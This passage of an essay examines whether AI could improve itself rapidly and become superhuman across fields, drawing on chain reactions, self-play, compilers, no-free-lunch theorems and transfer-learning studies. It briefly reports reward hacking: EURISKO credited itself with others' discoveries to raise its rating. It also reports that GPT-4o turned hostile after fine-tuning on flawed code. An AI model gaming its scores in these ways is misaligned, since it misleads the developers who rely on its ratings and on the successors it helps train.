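Both sides also use analogies when they argue about AI risk in general. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and Yann LeCun, an optimist, compared a personal AI assistant to a spam filter. They agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about causes and forecasts. Across all the interviews, speakers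 left about a third of their causal claims unstated, though a good analogy usually depends on such claims.

### Chain reactions

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Starting from N₀ fissions, the number after n generations is

N = N₀kⁿ

Raising k by about 2 per cent, from 0.99 to 1.01, turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. At 0.99, a thousand fissions fall to about 370 after a hundred generations and to practically none after a thousand. At 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 after a hundred generations and to about 21 million after a thousand.

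On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started a self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. They raised k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, to about 1.0006, just above the threshold of 1. The pile's power doubled roughly every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down at about half a watt. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used the pile to argue that AI self-improvement could have a similar threshold, above which it would continue without further human effort.

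The arithmetic carries over, because it applies to any process in which each event causes more events like it. But Fermi knew the value of k, because his group had built some 30 smaller piles to test the materials and counted neutrons as they stacked each new layer of the final one. From these counts they correctly predicted that the pile would become self-sustaining at about the 57th layer. They also knew that the growth would be slow, because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 per cent, emerges after a delay of seconds or more. Without that delay, the power would have doubled in about a second.

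Nobody had similar measurements for AI when Yudkowsky drew the comparison. Later estimates of a reproduction number for AI progress are based on research done by people. Forethought expects automated researchers to find gains in network architectures, training methods, data and the software around the model. The number of further discoveries that each discovery leads to might vary by area, from none to several.

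The pile's k also stayed almost constant during the run, because the reaction used up very little uranium. In AI, each improvement changes the system that finds the next one, so k could rise as the AI gets better at research or fall as the easy ideas run out. AI progress could therefore cross the threshold and later drop below it.

A multiplication factor, k, above 1 doesn't make a process fast, either. Both a bomb and Fermi's pile have a k above 1, but the bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, while the pile took minutes to reach half a watt. The pile therefore illustrates a threshold well but is a poor guide to the speed of a takeoff. Its most useful lesson may be that Fermi could measure the multiplication before the reaction could sustain itself.

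### Self-play in Go and chess

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. A more general successor, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

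The program repeats a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the player who won.

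Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, π(a) is the probability given by the search and p(a) is the probability given by the network. The first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search.

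The loop works because search makes any given network a stronger player, and training then builds some of that strength into the network. Search raised the final network's Elo rating from about 3,050, when it played its first guess, to about 5,190.

Go also has exact rules, so a program can simulate the game perfectly and determine the final score easily and with certainty. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, about 19 per second, always against an opponent of its own strength.

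This is strong evidence that progress needn't pause at the human level, at least where a system can learn from its own attempts, but much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero never changed its learning algorithm or designed a successor. People had written its training loop, and its rating curve flattened as training went on. The three days of training also came after years of human research into how to build such a program.

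AI research has no equivalent of the rules of Go, because the only sure way to find out how a new training method performs is to train something with it. A company with 100,000 chips could run 4.9 million small experiments in about two days, each using one chip for an hour, but only a handful of three-month training runs a year. How closely AI research resembles Go therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, and Chan and colleagues found the evidence on this mixed.

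Self-play can also leave odd weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, a program that had learned Go in much the same way. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into positions that rarely come up in self-play. A strong amateur then learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15. Even in Go, which is about as favourable a case for self-play as there is, a program that was superhuman on average still played some positions badly enough to lose to an amateur.

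### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research can be scored well enough for AI to master it abruptly. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. By 2030 he expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field. He calls this superintelligence, though it is closer to a demanding definition of AGI.

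His main evidence is mathematics. In 2023 the models he describes couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, adds what he calls a "claimed proof" of the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the seven, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. According to the newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model working in Lean can have its proofs checked almost as easily as AlphaGo Zero could have its games scored.

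Patel thinks current models get these results through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that the same strengths are useful in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a new concept can be worth more to them than many solved problems, whereas an AI company mostly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models better, even if nobody knows why it works. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified its key ingredient before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him how people could have invented it two years earlier.

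Patel quotes an objection from Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a prize problem without being able to do either. His reply is fair but limited, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians, who stressed that solving open problems is only one of their field's goals. AI companies have narrower goals, which helps Patel's argument, but somebody still has to decide which problems are worth solving.

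Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a metric before a system can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague concepts into scores that a model can't game. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers can measure, for example, how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that good learning methods tend to work far beyond the task that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also generates images well.

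Patel also commissioned a comparison of public training data and network architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did, mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. Patel thinks this work requires expertise only in machine learning, so automated researchers might be able to do it, though the study can't show that they would do it well.

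How well a model predicts unseen text is a better score than most sciences have, but a developer can't tell from it whether the model can plan a clinical trial. Patel's other tests would become less informative with heavy use, because a laboratory that tried 10,000 designs and kept the one that did best on the relativity test might only have found a design that suits that test.

A well-chosen score can also lead researchers to reject a good idea. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's. A program that always chose the most accurate model would have kept Ptolemy's, with the Earth at the centre. Similarly, neural networks performed worse than other methods on many tasks for years before AlexNet. Automated researchers could keep working on a promising idea that scores badly,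 but they would need judgement to recognise it, and that judgement can't be trained directly on the score.

Patel (2025) was more doubtful, arguing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI were close to learning as people do, the approach of training it on verifiable outcomes would be doomed. He still thinks that current models are narrow, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he now expects that AI good at machine learning research would design more general successors.

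Even if AI research does resemble mathematics, the comparison supports only the first half of his forecast, that AI will soon be superhuman at AI research. He bases the second half, a year of hugely compressed progress, partly on how much work automated researchers could do. He estimates, in a quote on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, that each could do about 50 times as much per week as a person, because it would work around ten times as fast and never stop. Progress could rise by much less than the amount of work. Smith also points out that nobody counts AI's leap from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had solved as an intelligence explosion. People were still directing the research when it happened. A sudden gain in one field can therefore happen without a runaway loop, and it doesn't show that such a loop would follow.

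### Tools that improve tools

Technologies have helped to produce more of themselves for thousands of years. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball calls this weak recursion, and he calls the fully autonomous version strong recursion. Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, says strong recursion has never happened as far as anyone knows, and he sees almost no sign of it at AI companies yet. He still thinks weak recursion could bring faster AI progress over the next year or so than any seen so far.

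Iron production never grew explosively, because each extra tonne required more ore, fuel and labour. Shortages of chips and electricity could limit AI in a similar way. But history offers little evidence about strong recursion, because no earlier technology was capable of it.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang chose a closer comparison in his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a machine can run. Suppose a programmer writes the source code S for a new compiler that produces faster programs. The old compiler translates S into compiler A. A produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler made it. The programmer then has A translate S, and the result, B, produces fast programs and also runs fast. If B translates S again, the output is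 another copy of B:

A(S) = B, B(S) = B

The process has reached a fixed point after a single gain because S never changes. All of the compiler's methods for making programs faster come from the person who wrote S, and B doesn't gain new ones by running faster.

An AI researcher could rewrite S, so the compiler's limit doesn't apply to it in general, but the limit does apply to improvements that only make a system run faster. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent based on its Gemini models, had sped up one part of the software used to train Gemini by 23 per cent. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Every later run benefits from that saving, but the saving doesn't automatically lead to further improvements.

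Chiang also doubted that anyone can keep optimising a system for every possible situation at once, including unfamiliar ones. This is a better objection to unlimited general intelligence than the compiler example, but it doesn't specify a limit, so it can't show that the limit is near the human level. His argument about programming speed is weaker now. He imagined an AI with human ability writing a thousand lines of code a day, which would take more than a century to write the 45 million lines of Windows XP. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be millions of copies, so how much one AI can write matters much less, at least for work that many copies can share.

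Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which he began in the 1970s, could change its own methods. It contained heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new concepts and new heuristics. Each heuristic had a rating, and EURISKO could edit the rules, test the results and use the successful rules to look for more. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat used it to design fleets for a national tournament of a space combat game, and won both times. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory and EURISKO the rest.

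But EURISKO's self-improvement levelled off. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, explained that small random edits to a rule are useful only if the programming language suits the subject. In a language suited to heuristics, many edits produced another sensible heuristic. As EURISKO moved further from the concepts the language was built for, more edits produced nonsense, and a person had to improve the language. Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and spent most of his later career entering common-sense facts into a database called Cyc.

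Present-day models have largely escaped EURISKO's first problem, because they have learned a vast amount of general knowledge from text and can write sensible code in many languages. But they still have another of its problems, which AI developers now call reward hacking. EURISKO once produced a rule that looked for highly rated discoveries and added its own name to the list of their discoverers, which raised its rating without contributing anything. Reward hacking does more harm in a self-improvement loop, because a system that has gamed its test may go on to train the next system.

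In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that AI tools are making much of AI research easier, which should bring a year or more of rapid progress without a fast takeoff. Lambert presents this as a third possibility besides a one-off gain or an explosion. Lambert's definition of recursive self-improvement requires super-exponential growth.

### Economic growth and science

Hanson, who defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky, also found one of the best-known precedents for very fast growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into periods in which the world economy doubled at a roughly steady pace:

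| Period | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

If a new period brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double in three weeks to three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause.

This pattern rests on only two transitions, and the figures for prehistoric output are little more than guesses based on population. Growth has also slowed recently, with world output now taking closer to 25 years to double. The pattern shows that growth rates have changed enormously before, so the steady growth of the past century may not continue. But it describes a whole economy, so Hanson could, without contradiction, expect output to double every month and still deny that one AI would improve itself past everyone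 else.

Noah Smith draws a different lesson from economic history in his blog Noahpinion. Once a technology is useful enough to adopt, it raises productivity very quickly in the places that adopt it, and then the effect runs out. Smith cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines. If AI follows this pattern, it would bring many short bursts of growth in different industries at different times.

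Chollet's 2017 essay used science as its precedent for self-improvement. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists discover more. The number of scientists has doubled every 15 to 20 years, yet Chollet saw no acceleration in scientific progress. He judged that physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. He attributed this to harder problems, longer training and the difficulty of sharing results in a growing field.

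His measure of output is subjective, and the human brains doing the thinking stayed the same throughout. Copies of an AI would also start fully trained, which removes one of his three causes. But the problems would be just as hard, and millions of copies would still have to coordinate.

Even if Chollet's description of science is right, it leaves room for a large burst of progress. One simple formula that fits it makes total progress P proportional to the logarithm of all the research effort so far, C:

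P = a log₂ C

Every doubling of C then adds the same amount of progress. If effort doubles every 20 years, all past effort adds up to about 29 years' work at the current level. Suppose automated researchers raise effort a thousandfold. In the first year, C grows about 36-fold, or slightly more than five doublings, which amounts to a century of progress at the old pace. A second year at that level adds only about 20 more years of progress, and a third about 12. This calculation assumes that a thousand times the effort in one year is as useful as the same total effort spread over generations, which greatly overstates progress wherever experiments take time. But a sceptic who accepts the formula has to expect progress to surge before it slows down.

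### Choosing the comparison

The philosopher John Venn described the underlying problem in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Suppose that moving to Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. We could then predict with 90 per cent confidence either that the move would harm an Englishman with tuberculosis or that it would help him, depending on which group we put him in.

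Self-improving AI fits several comparisons equally well. It is a learning system that practises on its own attempts, like AlphaGo Zero, and software that works on software, like a compiler. It would also be a research community and a new source of economic growth. The forecast largely depends on which of these comparisons the forecaster treats as most important.

It would be less arbitrary to choose precedents by what caused their outcomes. Self-play succeeded because the score was quick to compute and certain, while the compiler stopped improving because nothing in the loop could produce a new idea. Researchers can check whether the same causes are present in AI development. They could measure how often a method that wins in small experiments also wins at full scale. They could also hold staff and computing power fixed and see whether a better AI researcher produces a still better one, and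 by how much. The precedents should include failures too, since people remember AlphaGo Zero much better than the many self-improving programs that failed.

Without such measurements, well-informed people can agree on the mechanism and still give very different odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of a software explosion within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put it above 50 per cent.

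## Whether gains in different abilities can be combined

Automated AI researchers would probably improve AI's ability to do AI research first. But a general superintelligence has to far exceed the best humans in practically every field, so the last abilities to reach that level determine when it arrives. How long that takes depends on how closely abilities rise together. Suppose that in each of 20 fields, AI has a 95 per cent chance of reaching that level within a year of AGI. If the fields all succeed or fail together, the chance of a general superintelligence within the year is also 95 per cent. If they are independent, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If progress in one field makes AI worse in others, the chance could be lower still.

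Chalmers's argument depends on other abilities rising along with the ability to design AI, but he considered the strength of that link an open question. Some critics think the link is negative.

### Kelly's case for trade-offs

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, denied that intelligence is a single quantity. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

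Kelly also argued from engineering that "you cannot optimize every dimension," a point that also appears in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version on his website, The Technium. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, but none of them very well. Machines as a group have long surpassed people at running, lifting and cutting, yet after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Kelly expected the same of artificial minds.

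Intelligence has many dimensions, but "smarter than humans" can still have a clear meaning. If a system is better than the best people at law, chemistry, programming and everything else we care about, it is smarter than humans however we weight those abilities. The phrase is ambiguous only for a system that is better at some things and worse at others.

The engineering argument has a similar gap, because a trade-off limits how a designer can divide capacity between abilities but not how much capacity there is to divide. Suppose people have 10 units of capacity, with 5 in each of two abilities. An AI with 100 units faces the same trade-off but can have 50 in each. A specialist with all 100 in one ability would beat it at that ability, but a superintelligence only has to beat people. A modern phone, which is also a map and a telephone, takes worse pictures than the best dedicated camera but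 much better ones than an early digital camera.

The comparison with physical machines is even weaker, because software is much easier to combine. A crane would get in the way of a sewing machine, so nobody combines the two, but an AI that plays mediocre chess can run a chess program whenever it needs a good move.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed Kelly's argument into a "no free lunch" principle, which holds that getting better at one skill always means getting worse at something else. The name comes from a group of theorems about learning and search. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains that, under these theorems, all learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases if every possible problem is equally likely.

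Suppose, for example, that a program has studied some labelled photographs and must say whether each of three new ones contains a cat. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely, any set of guesses gets three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one case. The average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as tossing a coin, so a program that learned the labels perfectly does no better on average than one that always gives the opposite answers.

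Scientists often choose between methods by testing each one on data they held back and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert points out that a scientist who kept the worst method would do equally well, averaged over all possible problems.

These theorems apply to people too. If every pattern were equally likely, nobody could learn anything from experience. The theorems therefore can't rule out a general artificial intelligence without also ruling out the general learning that people already do.

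People can learn because the world has structure. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average across a finite set of problems. Every problem in the set has to be equally likely, and the set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the values in any problem produces another problem in the set. For someone looking for the highest point in a country, a map with its altitudes scattered at random would have to be as likely as a real map. On real maps, nearby points usually have similar altitudes, so walking uphill helps. Igel and Toussaint report that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

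Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure this structure by how far a computer can compress data. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If x is a random string of n bits, then

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

so the chance of shortening it by even 100 bits is at most about one in 600 billion billion billion. Real data compresses easily, and neural networks tend to prefer simple patterns.

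This preference applies to more than one subject. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned to make useful predictions. The history of machine learning also suggests this. Researchers once built separate kinds of system for images, speech and text, but the transformer now handles all three.

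Wolpert cautions that knowing some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell us which method to use, because a method works only as well as it matches the problems it is applied to. The theorems therefore allow for a method that learns better than people do about everything in the actual world, with weaknesses only in problems that never come up, such as finding patterns in pure noise. But they don't imply that anyone will find such a method.

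### Why the brain's limits need not bind a designer

Brains face severe trade-offs. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or 60 per cent in newborns, according to *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008). A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous.

The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, describes further limits. Small, densely packed neurons seem to process complex information better because signals travel shorter distances. But human neurons are already close to the size at which random electrical activity makes them misfire. Adding neurons instead makes the brain larger, so signals take longer to cross it.

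Bostrom and Sandberg proposed testing any suggested enhancement to people by asking why, if it would be so useful, we haven't already evolved to have it. They thought there were three kinds of good answer, and an AI designer could give any of them.

The trade-off between ability and energy use may be less strict for an AGI than it was for our ancestors. They often went hungry, so a brain that used twice as much energy could have been fatal. The designers of a data centre can accept energy demands that would kill an animal. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, though it can't necessarily do the thinking of five million people.

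A designer may also want something different from what evolution favoured. Natural selection favoured people whose offspring survived, which depended heavily on getting along with others. The blog post suggests that it was sometimes better to be likeable and rely on someone else's intelligence than to be clever oneself. An AI company, by contrast, can train a model directly for mathematics or programming.

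Finally, a designer may have tools that evolution lacked. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second at most, while signals in optical fibre travel around two million times as fast. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution often achieved with primitive materials what engineers still can't do with advanced ones.

These are good reasons to doubt that human ability is close to a natural maximum, but they don't show that surpassing it in every field would be easy. AI has trade-offs too. A larger model usually knows more but costs more to run and answers more slowly. But a developer can keep both a large model and a small one. If a better memory made people less creative, each person would be stuck with one balance, whereas an AI could use one setting to gather facts and another to come up with ideas.

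### Many specialists in place of one general system

A collection of systems might do the work of a general superintelligence even if Kelly were right that no single system could. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI might consist of very many services, each performing a task such as translating or designing a circuit. Some of the services would develop new ones. Whenever people needed an ability that no existing system had, they could have a new service built to provide it. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that the comprehensiveness of the services takes the place of generality in AGI.

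Drexler still expected AI to accelerate its own development. Automated research would improve the whole collection without any one agent rewriting itself. Most defenders of a fast takeoff now describe a similar process, but they expect the automated researchers to produce more general models.

Specialists have to work together, however. Ten of them have 45 possible pairings and a hundred have 4,950, so direct communication between all of them soon becomes unwieldy. A coordinator solves that problem, but it has to understand a project well enough to divide it up and to notice when two answers conflict. In drug design, for example, it would have to recognise that the chemist's preferred molecule is too expensive to manufacture. A good coordinator would therefore need fairly general intelligence.

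Even when a question belongs to a single field, a system of specialists needs a router to send it to the right one. Suppose each specialist answers 95 per cent of questions correctly in its own field and 60 per cent in others, and the router picks the right specialist nine times out of ten. The system is then right 91.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60), so a single model that got 92 per cent right in every field would beat it. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length. The router broke down for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

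Many language models also contain a form of routing. In a "mixture of experts", a small network sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many parallel subnetworks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design lets a model store more knowledge without a matching increase in the computation needed per token. The division of labour among the subnetworks develops during training and usually doesn't follow school subjects.

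Drexler wrote just before large language models became widely used. Since then, AI companies have mostly trained one general model and given it specialised tools, which suggests that combining abilities in a single system has so far involved a smaller trade-off than Kelly expected. If developers do have to build and test a separate service for each field, AI could still become better than people at everything, but at different times in different fields.

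### What correlated scores can tell us

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across almost every kind of mental test. A single common factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores. The blog post cites these correlations as evidence against Hoel, because we would expect negative correlations if each ability came at the expense of the others.

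But a correlation between abilities across people doesn't show what happens when someone improves one of them. In 2010 Adrian Owen and his colleagues published an experiment in which 11,430 people spent six weeks practising computerised tasks, including tests of reasoning, memory and attention. They got better at the tasks they practised, but there was no evidence that they improved at others, even closely related ones.

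Positive correlations also do not rule out trade-offs. A 2002 study of world-class decathletes found trade-offs between events only after the researchers corrected for differences in general ability. Better athletes are often better at both sprinting and distance running, but among equally good athletes, faster sprinters tend to be worse over long distances. Mental abilities could follow the same pattern. If they do, the correlations would support Kelly's critics on how much total ability can grow, but not on whether trade-offs exist.

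AI models also tend to do well or badly across the board. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this tendency to combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts that

score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known results. Because most models have taken only some of the tests, the overlaps between them make it possible to compare models that have never taken the same one. With invented difficulties of 130 and 150, and a slope of 0.1 for both benchmarks, the predictions are:

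| Model's ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |

If a model with an ability of 150 scored 35 per cent on the harder benchmark, it would be 15 points below the prediction. The single score leaves out such gaps, which show each model's particular strengths. In a separate analysis in late 2025, Epoch looked for the main pattern that remained after accounting for general ability. This pattern, which the analyst called "Claudiness", mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models. They were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

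Although a single score fits results on many benchmarks, this is weaker evidence than it seems that improving one ability improves the others. Among children aged 2 to 16, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but learning new words doesn't make a child taller. AI developers give each new model more computing power and better data and try to improve its results on many benchmarks at once, so scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. Benchmarks also mostly test work that is easy to mark, so the ECI provides little information about abilities such as running a company or choosing a worthwhile research question.

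### Training in one field and testing in others

The more direct test is to train a model in one field and measure how its performance changes in the others. Training a neural network on mathematics can make it worse at other things, because the same weights serve many tasks. This long-standing problem is called catastrophic forgetting.

Experiments published in 2025 found that how training on one task affects performance on another depends heavily on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate city streets using compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right" instead. Before this training, it chose the correct step 80.8 per cent of the time on the left-and-right test. Fine-tuning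 on compass directions cut this to 1.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning on them raised it to 91.8 per cent.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between whole fields. They tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, and for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. Because the models differed in many ways, they also trained copies of one 14-billion-weight model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved in other fields too, whereas the fine-tuned copies often lost general abilities.

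One explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it changes the model less. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in *RL's Razor* that models forgot more the further training shifted their answers on the new task. If so, developers can measure and reduce forgetting rather than accept it as a fixed consequence of learning.

Transfer also depends on what a model already knows. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. Models improved easily in mathematics, programming and science when trained on other areas. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are much rarer in pretraining text, they needed training in those areas. This suggests that some apparent transfer is the model drawing on knowledge it already had. That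 may make superintelligence harder to reach, because no existing text shows how to do chemistry or law far better than the best humans.

Narrow training can also have broad, unintended effects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The problem was the model's behaviour rather than its abilities, but a developer who improves one skill still has to check how the model behaves everywhere else.

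Developers can also train specialists separately and combine them afterwards. In the simplest form of model merging, they start with several copies of a base model, train each on a different subject and add the changes together:

merged weights = base + w₁(maths copy − base) + w₂(code copy − base)

The numbers w₁ and w₂ set how much of each specialist's training the merged model keeps. If mathematics training raises a weight by 0.3 and programming training lowers it by 0.3, the changes cancel out when w₁ and w₂ are equal. Merging therefore works best when the specialists have changed different weights, or have changed the same weights in the same direction. The AI company Cohere built its 2025 model Command A by merging specialists in areas such as code, mathematics and safety, and reported only a small average drop in performance compared with the specialists.

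DeepSeek used another method for its V3.2 model in the same year. It trained specialist models in six areas, including mathematics and programming, and used them to generate training data for a single general model. According to DeepSeek, the general model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the gap.

This is fairly good evidence that one model can keep gains from several checkable fields with modest trade-offs. It is much weaker evidence for fields such as management or diplomacy, where nobody can quickly score an attempt. The experiments also tested models below or near human level, so they would not have revealed a trade-off that appears only far above that level.

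### Narrow and broad capabilities

The distinction between checkable and uncheckable work matters more in a self-improvement loop, because the loop needs only some abilities to keep going. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this by separating narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy.

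The model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. With staff, computing power and other outside inputs fixed, efficiency keeps growing faster if

a + bc > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of current efficiency on the rate of further improvement, *b* is the effect of narrow capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on narrow capability. Broad capability doesn't appear, so AI research could accelerate while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a farm barely changed.

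For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition needs another term:

a + bc + s > 1

The term *s* measures how the effect of efficiency on broad capability changes as efficiency rises. It is negative if later gains in efficiency raise broad capability less than earlier ones did. Suppose a + bc is 1.2 and *s* is −0.3. Each tenfold rise in efficiency then makes efficiency grow about 58 per cent faster but halves its effect on broad capability. Broad capability therefore grows at about 79 per cent of its former rate, even though AI research speeds up.

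Cunningham and colleagues guess that the equivalent of *s* is close to zero when they measure ability by the ECI, because ECI scores have risen steadily with each multiplication of computing power. But the ECI mixes narrow and broad capabilities and favours tasks that are easy to mark, so we can't use it to tell whether *s* is near zero for broad capabilities alone. Their calibration also suggests that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration even in the simpler model with one kind of capability.

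They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. It might solve old problems in mathematics and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. But they call their clean division a strong simplification, since programming, for instance, is both part of AI research and a large part of the economy.

A similar problem can arise inside AI development. In a separate model, Cunningham and colleagues consider two algorithms that a system needs, only one of which AI can improve. Let A₁ and A₂ be their efficiencies and A the efficiency of the whole. If the computing costs of the two add together, then

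1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

With A₁ fixed at 1, improvements to the second algorithm have the following effect:

| A₂ | Total computing cost (1/A) | Overall efficiency (A) | Effect on A of raising A₂ by another 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

The first tenfold improvement nearly doubles overall efficiency, and the second raises it by less than a tenth. However much A₂ improves, A cannot exceed 1. Progress speeds up while AI works on the part it can improve, then stalls, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

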